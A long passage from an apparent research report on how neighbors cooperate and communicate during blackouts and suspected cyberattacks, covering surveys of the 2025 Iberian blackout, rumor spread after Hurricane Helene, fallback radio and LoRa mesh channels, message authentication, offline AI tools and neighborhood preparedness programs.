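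Ukraine is good evidence that deliberate attacks on a grid do not by themselves stop neighbors from helping each other. It is weaker evidence about how people behave when the attacker is hidden, because Ukrainians can hear the missiles and know who fired them. Most outages there also follow published schedules, so neighbors can more easily plan who will cook and who will charge the phones.

### Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025

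The Iberian blackout is the best available test of how people respond when the cause is unknown. Power failed at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time and stayed off for about ten hours in most places. Phone and internet service failed too. Investigators later traced the blackout to excessive voltage, but on the day neither the Spanish nor the Portuguese government could rule out an attack.

Spain's public polling institute, CIS, surveyed residents within five days of the blackout. Of those surveyed, 88.2 percent rated the conduct of neighbors and others they met as good or very good, and 3.8 percent rated it as bad or very bad (*88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout*, 2025). About 78 percent said the blackout had not frightened them. Even so, 26.6 percent thought someone had caused it deliberately, for example by a cyberattack, while 46.2 percent thought it was an accident or a fault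 in the system.

CIS did not publish how the answers to the two questions overlapped. But even if everyone who rated their neighbors badly also suspected a deliberate act, they would make up only about one in seven of those who suspected one. So most people who suspected a deliberate act did not rate their neighbors badly.

This is strong evidence that a day of suspicion does not spoil relations between neighbors, but it does not show how people would behave in the second week of an outage. Ten hours without power in mild weather is not very hard on people, and respondents rated behavior they had seen rather than reporting their own. By the time of the survey, the power was back on and the grid operator had said that it saw no sign of an attack.

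People were much less satisfied with the authorities. In the same survey, 59.6 percent thought the Spanish government had given too little information. In Portugal, the consumer complaints site Portal da Queixa surveyed about 3,000 people. The Portugal News (2025) reports that 84 percent named the loss of communications as the main difficulty and more than 41 percent thought public bodies had handled the situation badly. Users of a complaints site may well be harder to please than the general public.

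Radio helped: about half of the Spanish respondents already had a battery-powered set, 62 percent listened to the radio that day, and 89 percent of respondents rated what they heard very positively. In a representative survey of Spaniards, people who thought they had received enough information tended to be less afraid (González del Pozo, 2025). Information may calm people, or calm people may be more easily satisfied with the information they get.

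### How rumors grow

In 1947 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumor depends on how important the subject is multiplied by how ambiguous the evidence is. If either is close to zero, little rumor spreads, so a clear answer can stop a rumor even when the subject is very important. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani argued in 1966 that rumor is news people put together for themselves when official channels cannot meet the demand. A blackout raises both importance and ambiguity while shutting down the channels that would normally supply an answer.

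A false claim that Russia had caused the Iberian blackout appeared about 20 minutes after it began, in a fake CNN International story that quoted the president of the European Commission. Menos Fios' *Russian cyberattack is hypothesis behind blackout that affected Europe* summarizes a study of the claim by MediaLab, a research group at the Lisbon university ISCTE. MediaLab blamed an "information vacuum" created partly by weak official communication. Over the following week, 12 percent of posts about the blackout seemed to believe or spread such theories, and 6 percent denied them.

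Officials could not easily tell people what had caused the blackout. VisionWare reports that a Portuguese minister, asked on television about a cyberattack, said it was possible but not confirmed. That was true, but it probably made the rumor more believable. Portugal's cybersecurity center warned people about disinformation the same day. Observador (2025) reports that the Spanish grid operator ruled out an attack the next day, based on preliminary information, and an earlier denial would have been a guess.

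Professional news outlets spread a second false explanation. According to EDMO's *Disinformation about the blackout went around the world* (2025), CNN Portugal, Sky News and the BBC reported shortly after 4 p.m. Spanish time that a "rare atmospheric phenomenon" was to blame. They attributed the claim to Portugal's grid operator, which denied making it. Relying on established media would not have protected people from that rumor.

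Estimates of how many people believed false stories depend on how researchers ask. *Majorities of the Spanish and UK public exposed to climate disinformation* (Monzón, 2025) reports a survey for Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), a campaign coalition, in which 70 percent of Spaniards believed at least one false claim about the cause. CAAD's *Iberian Blackout Polling* (2025) includes a Russian cyberattack and extreme temperature variations among the false claims. Counting everyone who believed at least one claim produces high figures. If each of five false claims independently convinced a fifth of respondents, 67 percent would believe at least one. The CIS figure of 26.6 percent is a better guide to how many people suspected an attack.

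A rumor's effect on mutual help depends mostly on whom it accuses. People who blame Moscow have no reason to refuse to help their neighbors. One personal account from Spain, The Cartographer's Tale's *The blackout*, mentions people in the street who blamed Vladimir Putin, but also a man who said that "los moros," a disparaging term for North Africans, had attacked the country. If an outage went on long enough, a rumor like the second could put North African neighbors in danger.

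### Helene and distrust of relief

In September 2024, floods from Hurricane Helene cut roads, power and phone service across western North Carolina. Many of the rumors that followed accused FEMA, the federal relief agency. People online claimed that it would give survivors no more than $750, that it had spent its disaster money on migrants, and that it would take the land of anyone who accepted aid. The $750 was real, but it was a first payment for immediate needs, and survivors could apply for more. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism, counted 33 false posts about the storm on X that together had more than 160 million views.

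In mid-October, FEMA briefly paused some of its work in the area after a report that armed militia members were hunting its staff. The Rutherford County sheriff's office then arrested one armed man and said he had acted alone. FEMA had good reason to be careful, but as in New Orleans, officials held back help partly because of an exaggerated report.

The same communities cooperated very well among themselves. Churches and volunteer fire departments became supply hubs, and mule teams carried goods to cut-off homes. In Asheville, where tap water was not safe to drink for 53 days, volunteers hauled water to apartment buildings so residents could flush their toilets. People distrusted the federal government while being generous to their neighbors, much as in Cordova. Anyone who did not apply for aid because of a rumor lost out, and nobody appears to have counted those people.

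Some of the distrust had a basis. After Hurricane Milton hit Florida two weeks later, FEMA fired a supervisor who had told workers to skip homes with Trump campaign signs. Incidents like this make similar false claims harder to rebut.

AI-made pictures add to the ambiguity. Photographs used to settle many rumors, but now someone may have to check in person. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, fake images showed the Hollywood sign burning, and in October 2025 fake videos of Hurricane Melissa circulated while Jamaicans were looking for real information. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in northwest England, a picture that seemed to be AI-made showed a railway bridge in Lancaster partly collapsed. Network Rail stopped trains until staff had inspected the bridge, which was undamaged.

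In a complete communications failure, people in the affected area would not see such pictures. Outsiders who decide where to send boats, money and repair crews would see them and have few reports from there to check them against.

### November 2026

The apparently accidental Microsoft and FAA failures of November 12 and 13, 2026, show how quickly Americans now suspect an attack. Sullivan (2026) interviewed stranded travelers for *Could everything be broken?* A physician assistant in Chicago said the week made her wonder, "is this a cyberattack?" A woman in San Diego did not necessarily believe the government's explanation. But a teacher whose plane sat on the tarmac for four hours said everyone on board was cordial.

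More failures followed, including one on November 16 that kept some Chase customers out of their accounts. Warnings of cyberattacks and the "end of days" spread online. Skinner (2026), in *Doomsday mistakes to avoid as mass outages hit US*, reports that President Trump said he was not concerned and that such things are "life." Vice President JD Vance canceled an appearance in New York to stay in Washington for meetings about the outages. People who notice that officials sound calm but change their plans may reasonably conclude that something is wrong.

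*Cash, power supplies and printed documents* (Wright, 2026) reports that Google searches for "emergency preparedness" also jumped in November. Searching was a sensible response to a fright, but several people in Toronto told reporters they were not ready for a major outage, so more searching did not necessarily mean more preparation. None of these failures cut off power or phones across a region, so they provide evidence about suspicion but hardly any about cooperation.

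### Evidence that would settle it

Disaster researchers generally expect the cause to make little difference to how people first behave. Wachtendorf told Skinner that the usual difficulty is getting people to protect themselves at all, and thought preparation useful whether the next outage came from a cyberattack, a hurricane or an earthquake. Evidence from September 11, the London bombings and the Iberian survey supports the view that the cause matters little in the first day or so, and evidence from Ukraine supports it over years when the attacker is known.

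The case for expecting division starts with Freudenburg and with Picou and colleagues, who wrote about contamination rather than cyberattacks. It also has some experimental support. Hanna Zagefka and colleagues reported in 2011 that people were less willing to donate to victims of human-caused disasters than to victims of natural ones, partly because they blamed the victims more. But those victims were distant strangers, often in wars and famines, and it is harder to blame a neighbor who lost power at the same time.

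So far, the first view better fits the evidence on help between people who can see one another. The second better fits the evidence on trust in institutions, the treatment of people whom others link to the attacker, and the months afterward. No past case combines an invisible attack, an unknown attacker and weeks without power, so either view's prediction for such a case is a guess. Four comparisons would help decide between the views.

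| What to compare | If the cause matters little | If suspicion divides people |
|---|---|---|
| Helping after an attack and after a storm, with outages of similar length | About equal | Less after an attack, especially between strangers |
| People in one outage who do and do not suspect an attack | Both help equally | Those who suspect an attack help less |
| Who receives help | The same people as after a storm | Fewer people from groups that others link to the attacker |
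| Trust between neighbors over the following year | A slow decline as people tire | Sharp falls when blame, claims and lawsuits begin |

The second comparison is the easiest, because CIS already has both answers from the same respondents and would only need to tabulate them together. Researchers could also run an experiment in which they describe the same blackout to all participants, vary the stated cause, and ask them whom they would let in to get warm. Participants may overstate their generosity, but they should do so about equally for each cause, so the differences would still be informative. Researchers cannot make the first comparison until an attack causes a longer blackout, because the blackouts that hackers have caused so far lasted only hours.

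## Sending and checking messages without phones or the internet

People who still trust their neighbors after a suspected attack need a way to reach them. The table compares six fallback channels, which are ways to pass messages when phones and the internet are down. In the table, a repeater is a radio station, usually on high ground, that picks up weak signals and resends them at higher power. LoRa, short for "long range," is a type of low-power radio that sends short texts slowly over long distances. Prices and ranges are rough figures for the United States.

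| Channel | Range | Power | Skill or license | Cost | What could still disable it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting points, runners, notice boards | As far as people can walk or cycle | None | None | Paper and pens | Blocked roads, a curfew, or nobody knowing where to go |
| Broadcast radio | Tens of kilometers; hundreds for AM at night | Batteries for the set, a generator for the station | None to listen | $20 to $40 a set | A station without fuel, or hackers in its equipment |
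| Amateur and two-way radio | 1 to 3 km between hand-held sets in a town; 50 km or more through a hilltop repeater | Rechargeable batteries | An exam for amateur radio; a fee but no exam for the General Mobile Radio Service (GMRS) | $25 to $50 a set | Jamming, or a repeater with a dead battery |
| LoRa mesh devices | About 1 km in a city; far more between hilltops | A small battery or solar panel | Some setup beforehand | $20 to $40 | Jamming, too much traffic, or a flaw in the software they share |
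| Bluetooth phone apps | Under 100 meters from phone to phone | A charged phone | Installing the app beforehand | Free | Too few users, or a flaw in the app |
| Satellite phones and terminals | Anywhere with a clear view of the sky | A battery for a phone; 25 to 100 watts for a dish | Little | About $1,000 for a phone, several hundred dollars for a dish, plus a monthly fee | An attack on the operator, jamming, or a lapsed account |

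### Paper, runners and broadcast radio

Paper notices cannot be hacked. After the March 2011 tsunami disabled their press, the staff of the Ishinomaki Hibi Shimbun, a newspaper in northeastern Japan, wrote the news by hand on large sheets of paper for six days and posted them at evacuation centers.

Runners are slower than any radio, and relying on them delayed Puerto Rico's clinics by hours after Hurricane Maria. Direct Relief, a medical charity, reports that a clinic in need of generator fuel first had to send someone to the emergency operations center in San Juan. The association that represents the island's 67 community clinics had to visit each one to learn how it was doing. Direct Relief later bought 69 encrypted radios, of a type police and firefighters use, to link the clinics with the association. They cost more than $4,000 each, which a clinic can justify but a street of households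 probably can't.

A radio announcer can reach a whole region at once, but listeners cannot answer. WAPA Radio in San Juan stayed on the air through Maria when almost every other station went silent, and people came to its studio to have messages read out to relatives. FEMA equips 77 American stations with backup transmitters and power, and together the stations reach about 90 percent of the population. The weak point can be the link between the studio and the transmitter. In November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) warned that hackers had broken into the equipment some stations use for that link and had broadcast fake emergency tones and obscene remarks.

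### Amateur radio in Puerto Rico and North Carolina

Licensed amateur radio operators can talk across a region through a repeater. They can also bounce shortwave signals off the upper atmosphere to reach stations thousands of kilometers away with no equipment in between. Shortwave suits an island that has lost its cables and towers.

After Hurricane Maria, the American Red Cross recruited amateur radio operators to go to Puerto Rico. *"Force of 50" Amateur Radio Volunteers Deploying Throughout Puerto Rico* (2017), from ARRL, the national association for amateur radio, reports that more than 20 had deployed by October 2. They were to link police and utility managers, carry messages between residents and relatives on the mainland, and contact remote places that nobody had heard from since the storm.

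The work soon changed because nine hospitals urgently needed operators. There were too few to cover them all, according to ARRL's *Amateur Radio Volunteers in Puerto Rico Meet a Variety of Communication Needs* (2017). One volunteer said in ARRL's *Force of 50 Volunteers Puerto Rico Hurricane Recovery Mission Ends* that the Red Cross came to see the value of keeping hospitals in contact, so other volunteers took over the messages to families. A separate shortwave network, run by Salvation Army volunteers, operated for 167 hours over 22 days, according to ARRL's *Red Cross Asks Puerto Rico Amateur Radio Volunteer Team Members to Stay*. By the end, most of its messages went from elsewhere on the island to San Juan, where someone could pass them on by telephone or email.

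The twenty-odd visiting operators served 3.4 million people, or about one operator for every 160,000. That ratio understates their reach, because one operator at a hospital can request fuel that keeps every patient there alive. None of these accounts includes a count of the messages that got through or the people they helped.

After Hurricane Helene hit western North Carolina, the state had to handle a flood of 911 calls while cell service was failing (Hemphill, *Helene Response*, 2024). Amateur radio operators mainly used three repeaters inside the disaster area, including one on Mount Mitchell, the state's highest point at about 6,600 feet (Undark, *As Hurricanes Disrupt Phone Service, Amateur Radio Comes In Clear*, 2024). *Radio Active*, an article from A-B Tech, a community college in Asheville, reports that the messages included requests for medicine. One of the college's network administrators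 relayed personal messages and the county's daily briefings to neighbors in the town of Marshall.

DCReport describes how Thomas Witherspoon, a licensed amateur radio operator who had given radios to his neighbors, asked for help after a neighborhood meeting. He called the Mount Mitchell repeater with a list for the local fire department, and chainsaw chains, coffee and other supplies arrived the next day. He had internet access at home, but asked, "who would you email for that?" The radio was useful because people who could send supplies were listening. On a frequency that no official monitors, he would have reached only other hobbyists.

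Repeaters also need power. ARRL's *Ham Radio Serving Southeast US Recovery Efforts* reports that volunteers in Tennessee had to deliver donated batteries before a repeater covering much of the damaged area could return to service.

The US has more than a million licensed amateur radio operators, or about one in 340 residents, according to Undark. At that rate, 500 households would include three or four operators on average, though not all will have a working radio. GMRS radios don't require an exam, and the town of Black Mountain, near Asheville, has since chosen them so that residents can reach one another and the emergency services in the next disaster, WFDD (2025) reports.

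### WiFi that works when the internet does not

A community WiFi network connects routers on neighboring roofs by radio, so it can carry messages around a neighborhood even when its internet connection fails. The Red Hook Initiative, the Brooklyn charity that housed volunteers after Hurricane Sandy, had put up a few of these routers with help from the Open Technology Institute, a research group in Washington. The institute reported that as many as 300 people a day used the network after the storm, and that FEMA staff connected it to a satellite link. Residents used it mostly to contact relatives and find out where to get aid. Red Hook has about 11,000 residents, so the network served about one in 37 of them on its busiest days.

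That network depended on a building that happened to keep its power and on outsiders who brought a satellite link. The aid organization Mercy Corps later tried to provide power and satellite links in advance. Its *Signal found* (2020) describes equipping 15 community centers in Puerto Rico with WiFi, satellite phones, solar power and stored water. The hardest part was that technical knowledge varied widely between centers, and Mercy Corps had to hire contractors for some of the installation. It also trained volunteers at each center, and those at one center used the indicator lights to identify a faulty access point and restarted it.

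In *The User Perspective on Island-Ready 6G Communication* (2025), Janzen, Putz and colleagues surveyed 857 adult smartphone users in large German cities about what they would want from a network that worked only inside their own city. Comic strips showed respondents an earthquake, then a partly repaired phone network that could reach people and servers in the city but nothing outside it. Respondents ranked 23 types of app by how much they would use them, first in ordinary life and then in the cut-off city.

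| Type of app | Rank in ordinary life | Rank with local service only |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging | 1 | 1 |
| News | 5 | 2 |
| Crisis warnings | 21 | 3 |
| Social media | 2 | 4 |
| Shopping | 6 | 19 |

In a separate question about the hours after the earthquake, 72 percent said they would communicate with others through a messaging app and 22 percent through a crisis app. Respondents were guessing about an imagined event, and the sample left out people over 69, who are more likely to need help. Still, the answers suggest that people would mainly want short texts and local news, which take little capacity. Today's mobile networks mostly could not offer them. Janzen and colleagues explain that calls and data pass through a few central sites in each country, so a city cut off from those sites loses service even if its towers have power.

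### Phone apps and satellites

Phones can also send texts directly to one another by Bluetooth, with each phone relaying messages for the others. The best-known app for this is Bitchat, which appeared in July 2025. *Distributed Accountability in Democracy* (2025) notes that protesters in Nepal were soon using it. Cointelegraph reported that Bitchat was the second most downloaded free app in Jamaica when Hurricane Melissa struck that October.

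*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) describes the largest test so far. The government cut international internet access from January 8 to 18, and people downloaded Noghteha, an Iranian version of Bitchat, more than 72,000 times in the first three days. In Uganda, many people downloaded Bitchat when the government cut off the internet before that month's election. A Ugandan task force claimed to have blocked the app's Bluetooth traffic but gave no technical details.

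All these figures count downloads. Nobody has published how many messages got through, and anyone who hadn't installed the app before losing the internet would have needed a copy from someone else. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) says these apps rely on mass adoption. Suppose houses stand 20 meters apart along a road and one household in ten has the app running. The nearest phone running it is then typically about 200 meters away, at least twice the signal's range. Phones in a protest crowd are much closer together, so success at protests is weak evidence that the apps would work in a suburb during a blackout. They would work better in an apartment building, where phones are also closer together.

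Security has been a recurring problem. *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests* (2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of Bridgefy, an app protesters used in Hong Kong in 2019. Researchers also found serious flaws in Bitchat soon after its release, and its developers updated it. Noghteha's code is not public, so outsiders cannot check it.

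Satellite terminals work even when local cables and towers are broken. Activists had smuggled about 50,000 Starlink terminals into Iran since 2022, or about one for every 1,800 residents. The government began jamming them on January 11. Some areas lost up to 80 percent of the data at times, while others were barely affected.

Jamming takes equipment near the users, so a distant hacker would be more likely to attack the satellite company. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In July 2025, a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours. If every emergency hub in a region depended on the same satellite company, one such failure would cut them all off. Several recent phone models can send texts by satellite without extra equipment, which gives many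 more people access, but they still depend on the operator's systems.

### How much a LoRa mesh can carry

LoRa mesh devices are pocket-sized radios that relay one another's texts without a central station. Meshtastic, the best-known software for them, is free. Users type on a phone connected to the radio by Bluetooth. One suitable circuit board costs about $18, according to *Dual-Radio BLE-LoRa Hierarchical Mesh for Infrastructure-Free Emergency Communication* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026).

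*Bridging Technical Capability and User Accessibility* (Khamaisi, Kamer and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Meshtastic radios in the streets of Zürich. One radio stayed in place and sent a message every 30 seconds. The team left another at 100 meters as a relay and moved the rest farther away until the most distant one had received nothing for five minutes. On the default setting, Long Fast, messages reached 1,274 meters and 92 percent arrived. On a faster setting, Short Fast, they reached 786 meters and 59 percent arrived. The radios used 2 to 10 percent of their battery in an hour, so a charge would last 10 to 50 hours. *A Meshtastic-based LoRa Mesh System for Smart Campus Applications* (2026), on a system for a Colombian university campus, describes a solar-powered radio that could run much longer.

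These results somewhat overstate how well the equipment works. The team tested it in good weather with very short messages. More than 30 radios belonging to other people were also on the default channel and may have relayed some of the messages, so 1.2 kilometers may be more than a single radio can reach.

*Resilience Analysis in Off-Grid LoRa Mesh Networks* (Hernandez Ortiz, Quiroz Puentes and Rugeles, 2026) describes a laboratory test in Bogotá that replaced the antennas with cables and weakened the signal step by step on all eight radio settings. Slower settings tolerated much more weakening, as theory predicts. But the slowest reportedly worked through 180 decibels of loss, while the chip's specifications imply a limit of about 159. Some signal probably leaked around the cables, so the ranking of the settings is more reliable than the measured differences between them. Height matters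 more than any setting. A mesh around Wellington, New Zealand, has a working link of 254 kilometers between two high sites.

Capacity matters as well as range, because all radios that can hear each other share one channel. The channel's data rate determines how many messages it can carry.

1. **Airtime.** Take the text "Ana Ruiz, 14 Elm, 3rd floor, needs oxygen by 6 pm." It has 50 characters. Meshtastic's *Mesh Broadcast Algorithm* describes a 16-byte header on every message, and a few more bytes of formatting bring the total to about 70 bytes, or 560 bits. Meshtastic's *Radio Settings* gives the default data rate as 1,070 bits per second, so the text takes 0.52 seconds. The signals that open each transmission add about 0.24 seconds, for a total of 0.76.
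2. **Relays.** By default, other radios may repeat a message up to three times in succession, according to Meshtastic's *Settings*. Each one first listens for a moment, and stays silent if it hears another radio repeating the message. At best, then, a message that needs three relays goes out four times and takes 3.1 seconds of airtime.
3. **Sharing.** Two radios that transmit at the same moment can spoil each other's messages. If everyone transmitted at random, a standard result that Vakhnovskyi uses says that messages could get through for at most about 18 percent of the time. Meshtastic radios listen before they transmit, so they should do better, but radios too far apart to hear each other can still collide. Taking 18 percent as a cautious figure leaves about 660 useful seconds in an hour.

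| | Default setting (Long Fast) | Faster setting (Short Fast) |
|---|---|---|
| Airtime for one transmission | 0.76 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Messages an hour, no relays | About 870 | About 9,700 |
| Messages an hour, three relays each | About 220 | About 2,400 |
| Share for each of 500 households, three relays | One message every 2.3 hours | Almost five an hour |

On the default setting, even that share is optimistic. Each radio announces itself to the mesh every three hours, so 500 radios would send about 167 announcements an hour. If other radios relayed each one three times, the announcements would use about three-quarters of the capacity. The software spaces out some automatic messages on large meshes, but experience suggests this may not be enough. By 2024 the Wellington mesh had more than 150 radios, and at peaks its channel was busy more than 65 percent of the time, mostly with automatic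 updates. In *Is LongFast Holding Your Mesh Back?*, a post by Meshtastic's lead firmware developer, TheBentern, Wellington users report that texts became extremely unreliable and that switching the whole mesh to Short Fast fixed the problem.

TheBentern suggests considering a faster setting for networks of more than about 60 radios, and Vakhnovskyi cites a practical limit of 50 to 80 radios at the 2024 Burning Man festival. Vakhnovskyi, who founded a company that develops such devices, proposes sending local messages by Bluetooth and only the rest by LoRa, and calculates that 250 to 562 radios could then share a network. The calculation is based on data sheets, since the prototype's LoRa radio had not yet been switched on, and the paper's own formula does not give the upper figure.

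Five hundred households would do better sharing 20 radios, one for every 25 households, than with one each. Each radio could send about ten messages an hour on the default setting, and residents would walk their messages to the nearest one. The boards would cost about $360 instead of $9,000. MeshCore, another free system, saves airtime by letting only dedicated repeaters relay messages, according to EastMesh, an Australian community's wiki.

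A cyclist riding at 12 kilometers an hour would take 25 minutes to carry 100 written requests to a hub five kilometers away. The mesh would need almost half an hour to send them. Bicycles are therefore a reasonable way to move routine requests in bulk, and the mesh is better kept for the few urgent ones.

### Checking who sent a message

On most open channels, anyone in range can pose as a neighbor or an official. In August 2023, someone in Poland stopped more than 20 trains by broadcasting three radio tones, which triggered the railway's emergency system no matter who sent them. Authentication means checking that a message comes from the person or office it names. Encryption alone does not authenticate a message, because if everyone on a channel shares one key, a readable message proves only that the sender has the key.

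AI has made a familiar voice weaker evidence of who is speaking. In tests by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025), listeners thought an AI clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80 percent of the time, and correctly identified AI-made voices as artificial only about 60 percent of the time. AI voices would probably be harder to detect over a hand-held radio, which carries a narrow range of sound and hides small flaws. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

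Local radio channels have some protection from distant attackers. A hacker abroad cannot speak on a neighborhood's hand-held radios without a transmitter in range, even with a convincing cloned voice. Broadcast stations, satellite services and any mesh network with an internet gateway are easier to reach from far away.

| Method | What the receiver checks | What it needs in advance | How it fails |
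|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face recognition | The person | Neighbors who have met | Officials and volunteers from elsewhere are strangers |
| Agreed passwords | That the sender knows the right word | A list of words that people share in person | An eavesdropper reuses a word, or someone loses the list |
| Cryptographic signatures | A code that only the sender's private key could have produced | Keys and software on charged devices, and someone to vouch for each key | A stolen phone, a dead battery, or a newcomer with no key |
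| Printed lists | That the name, role, address and radio call sign match | A current copy at each meeting point | The list goes out of date, or an impostor has a copy |

Passwords work on an open radio channel only if nobody uses the same one twice. Two hubs can each keep the same numbered list of 100 random words. When one hub calls, the other asks for a word by its number, the caller reads it out, and both cross it off. An eavesdropper learns a word that will never be valid again. After 100 checks, someone has to carry a new list between the hubs.

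A digital signature lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether its text has changed. The sender's software calculates a code from the text and a private key, and the receiver's software tests it with a matching public key. Changing a single character makes the test fail. In the app that Khamaisi and colleagues designed for their Zürich radios, users scan a government ID and an administrator approves them before any emergency. The app checks each message's signature, the sender's certificate, and the chain of certificates back to a trusted source. People without a certificate can read messages but cannot post.

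That rule could shut out emergent groups, because nobody can enroll after the event if the approval server is down, a problem Khamaisi and colleagues acknowledge. Signatures also depend on sound mathematics, and it is unclear whether the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 affect the methods these apps use.

It makes sense to check messages more carefully when a false one could do more harm. A false request for blankets wastes an hour of a volunteer's time, so a name on the printed list is enough. A false evacuation order or a false claim that the tap water is safe could kill people, so before acting on either kind of message, a hub could ask for a password and, if time allows, send someone to the fire station or town hall to confirm it in person.

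Even perfect authentication shows only who sent a message. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The alert did come from the agency, but there was no missile, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction. A neighbor who honestly repeats a rumor would also pass every check in the table.

### AI on a laptop or phone

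An AI model downloaded to a laptop or phone before an outage works without a connection, as long as the owner can keep the device charged. It could help a hub translate notices into residents' languages, or answer first-aid questions when nobody can call a doctor. Most tests of these uses involve older or online systems, so they are an imperfect guide to current offline models.

Breena Taira and colleagues (2021) ran 20 common emergency-room instructions for patients through Google Translate in seven languages and asked native speakers to judge the results. The translations kept the meaning 82.5 percent of the time, ranging from 94 percent in Spanish to 55 percent in Armenian. Translation software has improved since, though versions small enough to run on a phone may lag behind the online ones. An occasional error is tolerable in a notice about where to find water if a bilingual neighbor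 reads it before it goes up. A medicine dose needs that check every time, but bilingual neighbors may be scarcest for the languages that software translates worst.

How useful a model's health advice is depends on the user as well as the model. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what was wrong and where to seek care. Some could consult one of three AI models, two of which people can download and run on their own hardware. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted them named one in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources. Users often left out important details or ignored correct suggestions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a frightened person at a hub could easily make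 the same mistakes.

Models that fit on a laptop have also been less accurate than the best online ones. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI reported that the model scored 42.5 percent on HealthBench, a test of health conversations graded against doctors' criteria, while its online model o3 scored 59.8 percent. In another test, on facts about people, the small model made up answers to 53 percent of the questions.

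For the most urgent emergencies, a printed card is safer than an offline AI model. Alexei Birkun and Adhish Gautam (2023) asked two online chatbots, 20 times each, what to do for someone who is not breathing. The answers usually left out essentials such as how hard and how fast to press on the chest. A card gives the same correct steps every time. An offline model is more useful for questions the card does not cover, such as how long an opened vial of insulin keeps without a refrigerator, especially if a nurse or pharmacist can check the answer. But a laptop running a model at full load can draw 50 watts, enough to charge about ten phones slowly.

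## Preparing neighborhoods before an outage

Printed lists, agreed passwords and spare radios help only if somebody sets them up before the power fails. But informal networks are flexible partly because nobody planned them. Cities and charities have tried several ways of preparing neighborhoods. Few of these programs have yet gone through the event they were designed for.

### Hubs, trained teams and meeting points

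A resilience hub is a building that residents already use, such as a community center, with its own power and water for emergencies. Mercy Corps set up 15 hubs in Puerto Rico, with hosts ranging from arts centers to farming cooperatives. Hosts had to be willing to offer the neighborhood free WiFi and to take over the internet bill after the first months, and some now pay it with income from their community gardens. Daily use is a sensible safeguard because residents will notice when the connection breaks.

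When Mercy Corps reported on the hubs in January 2020, it described no use of them in a real disaster. Better evidence comes from similar places. Hurricane Fiona blacked out all of Puerto Rico in September 2022, and Casa Pueblo's solar panels in Adjuntas kept working. In Louisiana, a coalition of congregations and civic groups has been installing solar panels and batteries at churches and community centers, and several opened to their neighbors when Hurricane Francine cut power in September 2024. So the equipment can survive a storm, and people do come. Nobody has measured how many of them would otherwise have been harmed, and a hub does little for someone who cannot leave home.

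Fire departments and emergency agencies also train volunteers as community emergency response teams. The model began in Los Angeles in 1985, and FEMA expanded it nationwide in 1993. In a course of about 20 hours, volunteers learn to put out small fires, treat the injured and search lightly damaged buildings. To show why training matters, FEMA's course material cites the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, in which untrained volunteers saved more than 800 people but about 100 of the rescuers died.

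Most evidence about the teams in real events comes from local accounts of members staffing shelters, directing traffic or checking on houses after a storm. Little research compares neighborhoods with and without a team after the same disaster. A blackout would call for few of the rescue skills. A list of members who live nearby and their habit of meeting would be more useful.

Some cities have chosen places where people should go when phones fail. Portland, Oregon, has about 50 sites where volunteers with radios would take requests for help after an earthquake and pass them to the city's emergency center. In Wellington, New Zealand, the city expects residents to open and run the meeting points themselves. Each one has a kit with instructions that a newcomer can follow, so it does not depend on one trained person getting there.

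Neither city has needed its whole network in a major earthquake since setting it up, so the evidence comes mainly from drills. Ukraine's Points of Invincibility have had far more real use. Soon after they opened in November 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly complained that many of those in Kyiv were not working properly. Officially mapped sites are of little use unless their generators have been tested beforehand.

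### Registers of people who need help

A register lists people who would need help in an emergency, such as those who use oxygen at home. Voluntary registers tend to miss most of them. In a June 2013 drill in New Orleans, Karen DeSalvo and colleagues used Medicare claims to identify 611 people with home oxygen machines or ventilators. Only 15 had signed up for the city's register. Home visits showed that the claims data were 93 percent accurate.

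The federal government now publishes counts of such patients by area and can give health departments the names in an emergency. Neighbors cannot see those names, and the data leave out people who are not on Medicare. The Puerto Rican community leaders who compiled lists before Hurricane Maria could act on them at once, but they could list only people they knew about.

Since 2013, Japanese municipalities have had to keep lists of residents who would need help to evacuate. Municipalities generally need a resident's consent to share their name with neighborhood associations in advance, but may share it without consent once a disaster threatens lives. In a communications failure, the emergency exception would help only if an official could still open the list and carry a copy to the neighborhood.

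### How long groups last

The next outage may be years away, so it matters how long groups last. The 20 New Orleans recovery groups that Montano studied each lasted at least three years, and 16 were still active in 2014, although most earlier research described emergent groups as short-lived. Their founders had not planned for them to last that long. One recalled, "We only thought we'd be open for 1-2 years."

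That survival rate overstates how well new groups survive in general, because all 20 groups had registered as nonprofits by early 2008 and had already come through their riskiest months. Groups that broke up before registering do not appear in the study.

Montano found that the groups lasted because a founder stayed, the neighborhood accepted them and they could raise money. Acceptance took time, and some groups earned it by repairing houses. Registration gave groups access to grants, and one founder raised almost $2 million. But some funders wanted a three-year record, which shut out new groups when the need was greatest. Groups also supported one another. A Monday coffee meeting of returning residents grew into an organization with its own offices.

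In 15 of the 20 cases, one person or founding figure carried the work through to registration. A city can offer such a person a room, a small grant or introductions, but it cannot easily produce one.

Registration does not necessarily ruin a group. The founder of a youth organization said its new board wanted written policies immediately, but that the basis of the work "remained pretty much the same." Montano interviewed only founders, however, and volunteers who left might have disagreed.

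By 2023, volunteers in some Texas mutual aid groups said they were exhausted, though their personal accounts don't show how many groups stopped work. Groups whose unpaid volunteers answer requests for money all year probably tire faster than groups with paid staff, such as several in New Orleans.

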